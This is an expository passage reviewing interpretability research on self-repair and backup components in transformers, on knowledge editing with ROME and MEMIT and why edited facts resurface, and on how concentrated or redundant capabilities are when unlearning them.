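Since the residual stream is a sum, each component's write accounts for its own part of the score of every possible next token, provided that we hold the final normalisation fixed. This part is the component's direct effect. Removing the component takes away its direct effect and may also change what later components write, so

self-repair = change in the score − change in the component's direct effect.

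Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and removing it lowers the score by only 1. The self-repair is −1 − (−2) = 1, so the rest of the model made up for half the loss.

The table shows three ways a later component B might behave when we remove a component A that adds 2.

| Behaviour of B | B's effect with A | B's effect without A | Change in score | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
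| Passive redundancy | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Less erasure | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

With passive redundancy, the right answer may still rank first after A is removed because B still adds its 2 points, but there is no self-repair. A backup contributes more when A is missing. With erasure, B normally cancels part of A's contribution, so it has nothing to cancel once A is removed. Backup and reduced erasure produce the same self-repair, but with erasure A and B together never added more than 1 point.

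### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run side by side and add their outputs to the residual stream. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored the correct name (here "Mary") above the other in 99.3% of such sentences. Three heads, which the researchers called name movers, performed most of the final step, attending to "Mary" and copying it to the output.

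The researchers then removed all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people. The gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%, because eight other heads now copied the right name. In the intact model, four of these backup heads had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied the repeated name, the wrong answer.

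Backup heads explained only part of the self-repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of a word the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour a second "love", and one of these heads lowers its score so that "war" becomes more likely. In the name task, the same two heads lower the score of "Mary". They lower it less when the name movers are removed, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead attend more to the copied name when the name movers are removed, because the name movers' output normally makes them attend to it less.

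Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model that often loses parts in training would benefit from having replacements.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a general explanation. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

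Researchers gave a transformer 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop would be expected to be at least that large, because later layers also lose some of their usual input.

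Later layers compensated for a removed layer in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more, as layer 20 did when the researchers removed attention layer 18. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The response was strongest and most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the layer's direct effect on each prompt explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Nearly all of the response there came from the MLPs, so the Hydra effect at that depth consisted mostly of MLPs lowering the score less, with little added contribution from attention layers.

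### Single heads on ordinary text

Prompts about names and facts test a narrow range of behavior, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They ran the model on a million tokens of its training text and recorded the score it gave the correct next token. Many heads showed self-repair, especially in later layers, and so did heads in other model families.

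The repair was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later parts of the model overcorrected, and the correct token's score rose after the removal. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to how much the score fell. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

They traced part of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, they looked at the tokens on which one late head had its largest direct effects. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's effect. Such neurons often lowered the correct token's score when the head was present and lowered it less when the head was removed. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among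 the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. A developer therefore could not prevent the repair by switching off the same few neurons on every prompt.

### Normalisation and re-averaging

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The cause is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Writes tend to point partly in the same direction, so removing one usually shortens the stream. The new factor S′ is then smaller, and everything that remains counts for more:

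change in the score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 15, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated, with much uncertainty, that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

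An ensemble that averages its members' outputs also compensates when it loses one. If five classifiers each give "wolf" a score of 2, the total is 10 and the average is 2. If we remove one, the total falls to 8, but we now divide by four, so the average is still 2 even though no classifier has changed its output. Final normalisation also divides the smaller sum by a smaller number, which makes it the part of self-repair that most resembles an ensemble.

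Rescaling exactly makes up for a removed write only if all the writes point in the same direction. Removing one of 25 equal, parallel writes shortens the stream by 4%, the same share that was removed. If the writes are perpendicular, the stream shortens by only 2%. Removing a write that opposed the others lengthens the stream, so rescaling weakens everything else. Rescaling also multiplies all tokens' scores by the same factor, so it can't put the right answer back on top once another token scores higher.

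### Finding backups by removing the primary heads

A backup may do almost nothing in the intact model, so a researcher who studies only that model could mistake it for an irrelevant head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measured how much each head mattered before and after they removed a chosen set of primary heads:

backup score = effect of removing the head without the primary heads − effect of removing it with them.

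The effect here is how much removing the head changes the model's output. If removing a head has an effect of 0 while the primary heads are present and 3 once they are gone, its backup score is 3. A head that matters equally in both cases, or in neither, scores 0.

If each head only added a fixed amount to a sum, removing it would have the same effect whichever other heads were present, so every head would score zero, ignoring rescaling. A positive score is therefore a sign of interaction. Gong and colleagues proved that the change in a head's effect is the sum of all the interactions that link it to the removed set, calculated by the same kind of inclusion-exclusion as the connected components of layers.

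They tested the method on GPT-2 Small's name task, with the three name movers as the primary heads. Removing these three heads reduced the gap between the names' scores from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. A randomly chosen backup had a higher backup score than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing.

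To check whether any damage would produce this response, the team removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose loss did about as much harm. The figure fell from 94% to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, in which compensation depended on what the missing block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance. In GPT-2 Small, holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the original 94% to 98%, so normalisation did not cause the response.

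The researchers then tested whether the heads they had found carry out the repair. They removed the name movers and froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so those heads still contributed their usual amount but couldn't react to the removal. Freezing the known backups eliminated a further 0.57 of the gap, and freezing the eight heads with the highest backup scores eliminated 0.90. Freezing eight random heads eliminated 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. Freezing would not affect passive redundancy, so this is direct evidence that part of the robustness comes from heads changing their outputs.

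The evidence beyond this task is weaker. The backup scores correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, which covered four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Compensation as a fixed response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components always respond to earlier ones in fixed proportion, and that removing a component only makes this response visible. The word "backup" suggests instead a component that switches on after a failure.

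They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting these neurons, the researchers varied the signal they carried by a dose λ. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. They proposed that a later component's contribution to the right verdict follows a straight line:

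contribution = a + γλ.

For example, if a = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone, and 4 when it is reversed. The same rule produces all three values, but an experimenter who compared only the first two might conclude that the component had switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

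If components switched on only after a loss, their contributions would stay flat over some range of doses and then rise. Instead, lines fitted to the results at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½, explaining 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Slopes tended to be steeper for components whose input weights lined up better with the core neurons' writes (rank correlation 0.73). This alignment can be calculated without running the model, which supports the view that the capacity to compensate is there from the start.

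In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. This is consistent with the results of Gong and colleagues, who compared only two states. A head that contributes 0.5 with the name movers and 2 without them gets a high backup score whether it follows a line or switches on suddenly.

The evidence favours a gradual response over a switch, but the two test doses lay between doses used for the fit, where many other smooth curves would also predict the response well. The response levelled off beyond λ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth, and they studied only true-or-false verdicts, apart from the name task. Their finding that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response may therefore not apply to the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda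 used.

The dose scale also shows that a standard ablation can reverse or strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for the false version. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes past the value for "false". On the false statement, it is a dose of 2, which doubles the normal signal.

### A search that found no backup

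Some behaviours may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how models predict whether a living or a non-living thing comes next. For example, "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". In GPT-2 Small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the study found sets of connections between components that reproduced at least 85% of the model's preference for one kind of word over the other.

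They then removed each set and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. In all four models, the best replacement reproduced less than 0.05% of the preference. The removed sets contained up to 16,806 groups of connections, so they might have included any backups. But when the researchers removed only the 20 most important groups, the best replacement still reproduced at most 5.6% of the preference.

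This counts against a compact backup, though the failure may have another cause. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important in these models. Cutting it could deprive every later component of information it needs, and deleting a transformer's first layer is similarly catastrophic. Punzo and colleagues also acknowledge that their search could have missed redundancy spread over many connections. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models also don't compensate for the loss of heads that perform some basic operations, such as attending to the previous token.

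### Robustness that comes from dependence

Removing one member of an ensemble does not change the outputs of the others. Self-repair is therefore evidence that a transformer's components depend on one another, as well as evidence of robustness, and it fits the refinement account better than the ensemble account. In the earlier example of 20 identical blocks that move an estimate towards 10, the first block adds 2, but deleting it lowers the final output by only 0.03 because every later block takes a larger step. The self-repair is almost complete even though the blocks have no diversity.

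Rushing and Nanda likewise suggest that self-repair may be a by-product of each layer reducing the error left by earlier ones. When a name mover is missing, the signal that a name is needed stays in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. As evidence, they found that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and do so in the name task when given the residual stream from the name movers' depth. A model whose layers work this way can repair itself without being trained to withstand damage, which would explain why self-repair occurs without dropout.

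Counterweights partly cancel the core neurons' effect in the intact model, somewhat like the colluding members of a jointly trained ensemble. Removing one colluding member leaves the other's offset unchanged, which ruins the average, but a counterweight's offset shrinks along with the signal it counteracts, so removing core neurons does less damage.

Backup heads also offer little protection against mistakes that reach them through the residual stream. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" a second time, GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Its eight backup heads did not prevent this. Independent ensemble members might have outvoted the mistake, but the backup heads take their input from the same stream as the name movers.

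### How removing one component at a time misleads

Because of self-repair, the harm from ablating a component understates what that component does. McGrath and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to be robust to the removal of more important components. Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model has two identical circuits, each sufficient to produce the answer. Removing either one alone does no harm, so researchers who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

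In GPT-2 Small's name task, removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a larger gap in transformers trained to sort. Removing certain components together lowered accuracy by 43.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.1 points when they were removed one at a time. Some of that gap arises because more components are missing. But in one of the ten training runs, removing components one at a time slightly raised accuracy on average, while removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

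The summed effects of single removals can also exceed the joint effect. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second run of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. This could happen if the layers depend on each other, so that removing any one of them causes most of the increase, though the experiment did not identify the cause. The sum of single-removal effects is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the joint effect.

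Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 487,344 possible sets of three, and the three name movers are just one of those sets. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for the name task by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The results agreed well for random sets and for whole groups of similar heads. But in a search for the worst case, they differed by up to 87% of the original gap between the names' scores, so even this detailed account of the task was missing something important.

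Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to identify the most important components. Repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so those few should still stand out. Estimating how much a component contributes, or claiming that one is unnecessary, requires more care. In the deletion experiments on image networks, freezing the later blocks' outputs would show whether those blocks had compensated for the missing one.

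## Editing facts that can be recalled by several routes

Researchers can make a language model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris by altering a single matrix of weights. Self-repair should make such edits difficult, because if later layers make up for a missing component, changing one layer should leave most answers the same. How the edit works bears on whether several layers each hold the fact, like the members of an ensemble, or share one source.

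### Causal tracing

Editing usually starts with a search for the layers that matter. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. A clean run saves the residual stream after every layer, at every token.
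2. A corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. A restoration run repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved state, at one layer and one token.

The effect of that state is

P("Seattle" with noise and the state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the MLPs' writes recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention layers' writes recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up a subject's properties at the end of its name, and that later attention layers copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

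### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

The same researchers' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The matrix receives a key k, which identifies the subject, and outputs a value Wk, which contains its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It averages the MLP's inner activations at the end of "Space Needle" over many short random openings. The average is the key k*.
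2. It uses gradient descent to find a write, v*, that makes "Paris" probable after the prompt but barely changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that k* produces v*:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. The matrix C records which directions keys usually take in ordinary text. If C were the identity matrix, another subject's key of the same length would receive 10% of the change if its cosine similarity with k* were 0.1, and none if it were at right angles to k*. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that many subjects share.

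In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in essentially all of 7,500 tests, and in 96.4% of tests with reworded prompts. The model's answers about similar subjects mostly stayed the same. But the edits work in only one direction, so changing how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" requires a separate edit.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduces MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, using layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. MEMIT calculates how the residual stream after layer 8 must change to produce "Paris". Layer 3 supplies a sixth of that change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the remainder after each layer is edited because the edit alters the input to later layers. After MEMIT inserted 10,000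 facts into GPT-J at once, the model gave the desired answer 96.7% of the time. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the figure was 21.0%, below the unedited model's 26.4%.

### Why one layer can outweigh the rest

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Even if several of them store the Space Needle's location, editing one can change the model's answer, because a layer can add any amount to an answer's score. Suppose six layers each add 1 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit makes one of them add 8 to the score of "Paris" instead. "Paris" then wins by 8 to 5, although the other five layers contribute exactly what they did before. If each layer had one equal vote, "Seattle" would still win by five to one.

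Several routes of recall may also share a common source. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Some attention heads read from "Colosseum" and raised the scores of "Italy" and related words, such as "Rome". Others read from "country" and raised the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. A third group did both, and MLPs also raised the scores of many countries. The model answered "Italy" because these contributions all favoured it, though most were too weak to produce it alone.

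The mechanisms that Chughtai and colleagues call independent are not independent in the sense that ensemble theory requires. A head that favours every country does not identify the correct one by itself. The heads that read from the subject also depend on the same state, which earlier MLPs have filled with the subject's properties, so an edit to those MLPs can change what all of these heads copy.

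### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where causal tracing indicates a fact is stored. They edited each of 652 facts in GPT-J at several layers and measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. The editing method ROME averaged more than 96% at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success. The tracing effect explained 1.6% on its own, and adding it to the choice of layer explained only another 0.1 percentage points.

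A ceiling effect explains part of this result, since edits that nearly always succeed leave little variation to predict. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, including tests with reworded prompts, and tracing was hardly more useful for erasing facts. Hase and colleagues suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and that an edit at one layer can override what several others add.

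An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that never stored the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) report an extreme case in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, where they edited a 7-billion-parameter model to answer more truthfully. A simple editing method worked much better on 16 heads chosen with linear probes than on 16 random ones. With optimized edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the attention layers. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. This probably doesn't mean that each of those five heads stored a complete copy of truthfulness.

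The location of an edit matters more if the aim is to remove the old answer as well as produce a new one. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed which sport the model associated with certain athletes. They edited either the parts that causal tracing selected or the MLP layers that look up the sport, which they identified by checking where linear probes suddenly became accurate. On multiple-choice questions, which the edits had not targeted, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

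Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the lost facts after tracing-based edits, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes on early layers could also still read the old sport almost perfectly after tracing-based edits. The retraining test was informative only for this task, because on a broader set of facts it recovered almost nothing wherever the edit was made.

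### How edits suppress the old answer

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) propose in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT leave the original fact in place. They suggest that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal for the new answer, "Paris", and that later attention layers attend to it so heavily that the original answer, "Seattle", no longer reaches the output.

To test this, they trained a mask that sets some of the edited matrix's weights to zero. Training rewarded masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's output close to the original. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 new ones. For MEMIT, they used 1,000 edits for training and 1,000 for testing. If every edit relied on different weights, a mask that reversed the training edits would not reverse the new ones.

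| Model | Method | Weights removed from one layer's matrix | Old answer preferred after the edit | Old answer preferred with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | ROME | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5% | 7.2% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | MEMIT | 8.8% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 7.9% | 0.0% | 70% |

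The last column covers edits that were not used to train the mask. "Preferred" means only that the old answer was more probable than the new one, but the masked model's top answer also matched the original model's in 60–78% of cases. On kinds of facts absent from their training, the ROME masks still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama, which they can't have done by memorising particular answers.

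In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score from 0.13 to 4.55, and the attention layers after it also contributed much more than usual. In Llama, the increase came later, in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the increase in both models. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME, the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%.

This is good evidence that edits share a mechanism and that enough of the old fact survives to be recovered. The evidence for excessive attention is weaker. Holmov and colleagues measured how much the attention layers added to the answer's score, which would also rise if the heads attended as usual but copied a stronger signal. Holding the attention weights at their values from the unedited model would separate the two explanations. The drop to 38% also needs a comparison with a random mask of the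 same size, since removing any tenth of a matrix might hinder editing.

The recovered answers also don't show that other layers held copies of the fact. The edited matrix is the original plus a change, and the mask leaves about 85–95% of the edited matrix in place, so weakening the change may let the same layer produce "Seattle" again.

### Old answers under altered prompts

Changing the prompt can also bring back the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when the prompt includes certain extra text. For the Space Needle, this text might be a short description of Seattle, the word "Seattle" repeated several times, or the question "Is the Space Needle in Seattle?"

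In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model edited with ROME, the old answer came back in 55% of tests with a description, 62% with repetition and 38% with a question. With AlphaEdit, a newer method, it came back in 73% of tests with a description. These figures overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers kept only the prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME or one of two other methods.

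To find the cause, Xie and colleagues copied residual stream states from a run with the added text into a run without it. Copying early-layer states at the end of the subject's name made the new answer less probable, but they found little sign of the old answer at that position. Copying late-layer states at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one.

Certain late attention heads were partly responsible for the old answer. When the researchers switched off the heads whose outputs most favoured it, its probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still more likely, so other components must have contributed to it too.

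The added text always names or describes the old answer, so some of these heads may copy "Seattle" from the prompt. A model that had never learned where the Space Needle is might copy it too. Repeating a third city, such as Denver, would show how often the model just copies. The mask experiment avoids this problem because its prompts don't mention the old answer.

Some edits fail even without a hint. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME scored much lower when tests reversed the edited statement or replaced a word with a synonym. The edits had evidently changed one association between words without changing related ones.

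### Facts that return after later edits

An erased fact can also come back when someone edits a different fact. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) used engram ablation. Unlike ROME and MEMIT, this method subtracts the part of the weights most associated with a few sentences about a fact and inserts no new answer. Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower's location from three small models, then the Colosseum's location, then the fact that the pancreas makes insulin.

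In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the Eiffel Tower answer was 0.05 nats before editing and 8.91 after the fact was erased. It fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum edit and to 4.85 after the insulin edit. The answer's probability dropped from 95% to about 1 in 7,400, then recovered to about 1 in 130. The fact had partly returned, but the model was still very unlikely to state it. In Qwen3-0.6B, the insulin edit lowered the loss from 13.20 to 9.88 nats. The third model, TinyLlama, had barely learned the fact and showed little change.

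The later edits may have disturbed the change that suppressed the answer. Spare copies are a less likely cause, since nothing in the later edits would activate one. Schessl also found signs that facts share weights. In Qwen3-0.6B, whether the model kept the Colosseum's location depended on the order in which the Eiffel Tower and Louvre facts were erased. The loss was 0.85 nats in one order and 6.50 in the other. The study covers only six facts, with one test prompt each and no repeated runs.

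### Copies or routes

Ensemble-like redundancy would require several layers to each hold a complete copy of a fact, so that any one of them could supply "Seattle" without the others. None of these experiments shows that. The answer could also return under a different prompt or after retraining if the model held one copy with several routes to the output. This explanation fits Guo and colleagues' results better, because editing the lookup layers changed answers in several formats at once. Those layers could still hold separate pieces of the fact that are useful only together.

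An edit that merely outweighs the old answer, "Seattle", doesn't show whether one layer or several produce that answer. Gradually reducing the edited layer's extra output would detect outweighing, because "Seattle" should reappear once the signal for "Paris" becomes weak enough.

To count the copies, researchers could replace the edited layer's output at the end of "Space Needle" with its average over many other subjects. This would remove both "Paris" and anything the layer still held about Seattle, which the mask does not do. They could then take the unedited model and replace the outputs of all the lookup layers except one with their averages, keeping a different layer intact each time. The prompts should not mention Seattle.

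| Arrangement | Edited layer averaged out | Only one lookup layer left in the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copies in several layers | "Seattle" returns | "Seattle", with any layer that holds a copy |
| Pieces in several layers | "Seattle" returns weakly or not at all | No single layer is enough |
| One copy in the edited layer, several routes | Neither city | "Seattle", with that layer only |

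Success with a single remaining layer would be stronger evidence than failure, because a layer that normally works with what the other layers write may fail without those writes even if it holds the whole fact.

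## Removing capabilities and unwanted behaviour

Removing a capability is harder than changing one answer. An edit that makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris only has to outweigh the old answer, but a developer who wants a model to stop giving instructions for making a poison must ensure that no part of the network can still supply them.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose any one of r routes through a network is enough to produce a behaviour, and an edit disables each route independently with probability q. Removal succeeds only if the edit disables every route, so

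chance of removal = qʳ.

An edit that disables each route 90% of the time removes a behaviour with five routes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To reach 95%, it would have to disable each route 99% of the time.

The calculation changes if the routes share a part, such as an early layer that identifies the poison, because one edit to that layer then disables all five routes. Even without a shared layer, some edits may damage every route more than other edits do, and by Eckhardt and Lee's formula the routes then fail together more often than independent ones would. The shared weaknesses that let one attack defeat every member of an ensemble therefore help a developer who wants every route to fail.

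A behaviour can also need all five parts, in which case it isn't redundant and disabling any one of them removes it. In the table, q is the chance of disabling each part or, in the middle row, the shared part.

| How the five parts produce the behaviour | Removal succeeds at q = 0.9 | Removal succeeds at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 59% | 0.2% |
| All depend on one shared part | 90% | 30% |
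| All five are necessary | 99.999% | 83% |

A capability spread over many components may therefore be very hard or very easy to remove. But if breaking one necessary component removes the capability, repairing that component brings it back.

Removal can fail even when there is only one route. The route may share weights with useful skills, which researchers call entanglement, so the developer has to stop before the edit is strong enough. Training may also suppress the behaviour while leaving the weights that produce it almost unchanged. Testing the edited model can help distinguish these causes from spare routes. If there are spare routes, the behaviour should survive the edit, whereas entangled behaviour should disappear along with useful skills. Suppressed behaviour should disappear under ordinary questions but return when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little more,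 even on unrelated text.

### How concentrated capabilities are

Some facts are harder to remove than others. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict which ones before any unlearning takes place. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and first found examples that unlearning readily erased and examples that resisted it. For each group they traced a circuit, meaning the connections between components that contribute most to the answers. The difficulty of a new example depends on how similar its own circuit is to these two:

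difficulty = (1 − similarity to easy) / ((1 − similarity to easy) + (1 − similarity to hard)).

An example with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to remove.

The score predicted which facts were harder to unlearn. Averaged over four unlearning methods, effectiveness was 57.8 out of 100 on the standard set of facts, 61.1 on a set chosen to be easy and 43.7 on a set chosen to be hard. Removing the hard facts also damaged the model's other knowledge more. The easy facts relied heavily on a few common connections, mostly between early and middle MLP layers, while the hard facts used a wider range of rarer connections, many close to the output.

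Cheng and colleagues interpret the wider range as a sign of redundant and entangled representations, but they did not test this. They counted how often each connection appeared across many examples. The counts would look the same if each hard fact had only one route and that route differed from fact to fact. An edit meant to erase hundreds of such facts would then have to change many connections, even though each fact was stored only once.

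Concentration also matters for hazardous knowledge. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) studied three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters using WMDP, a set of four-option questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapped the activations of one module at a time, in both directions. A module scored highly if swapping in the harmless activation lowered the model's preference for the right answer to the hazardous question and the reverse swap raised it.

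With the three subjects combined, the top 20% of modules accounted for 58% of the total effect in Qwen3-8B, 51% in Gemma-3-4B and 47% in Phi-4-mini. An even spread would give 20%. For single subjects, the figures were lower, between about 40% and 49%. The remaining effect was spread across many modules, with 21–30% of the combined effect falling outside even the top 40%.

These shares don't measure how many routes exist. Das and Roy tested modules one at a time and added the effects of the two swaps into a single score. If a module has a perfect backup, replacing its activation with the harmless one changes little, but the reverse swap can still raise its score. Five modules could therefore all rank highly whether each held a complete copy of some knowledge or all five were necessary. Reporting the two swaps separately, or swapping the activations of several modules together, would help distinguish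 these cases.

### Locating a capability before removing it

If a minority of modules matters most, editing only those should do less damage than editing the whole model. Based on this idea, Das and Roy's method finds the important modules, estimates the directions in which their inputs differ between hazardous and harmless questions, and removes the part of those directions that ordinary tasks do not use. It finishes by training only selected weights in the same modules.

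On Qwen3-8B, the method lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on general tests. Guessing would give a WMDP score of 25%, so more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing remained. Training the whole model to get hazardous questions wrong lowered the score about as far, to 39.8%, but kept only 87.4% of general performance, so locating the capability reduced side effects more than it improved removal. Editing the located modules also generally lowered the WMDP score more than editing an equal number of random ones, at least when the number was small or moderate.

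Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested four ways of locating knowledge first and found no clear improvement over untargeted edits:

- In a 67-million-parameter model, they split the weights into components and tried to delete those behind 34 facts. Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. Sometimes the method chose the same components for different facts.
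- In Qwen3-1.7B, deleting the components behind facts about film directors lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed related facts. An untargeted method lowered accuracy by about 70 points, although Proud and Fram did not check its side effects at that strength.
- In Gemma-2-2b, editing features linked to Harry Potter or Ireland made the knowledge harder to restore. So did editing several random sets of features.
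- In another version of the 67-million-parameter model, they reset the embeddings of 140 tokens that named particular people, places or things. Recall of the associated facts fell to 6%, but replacing those embeddings with ones adapted from a separately trained model brought it back to 77–82%.

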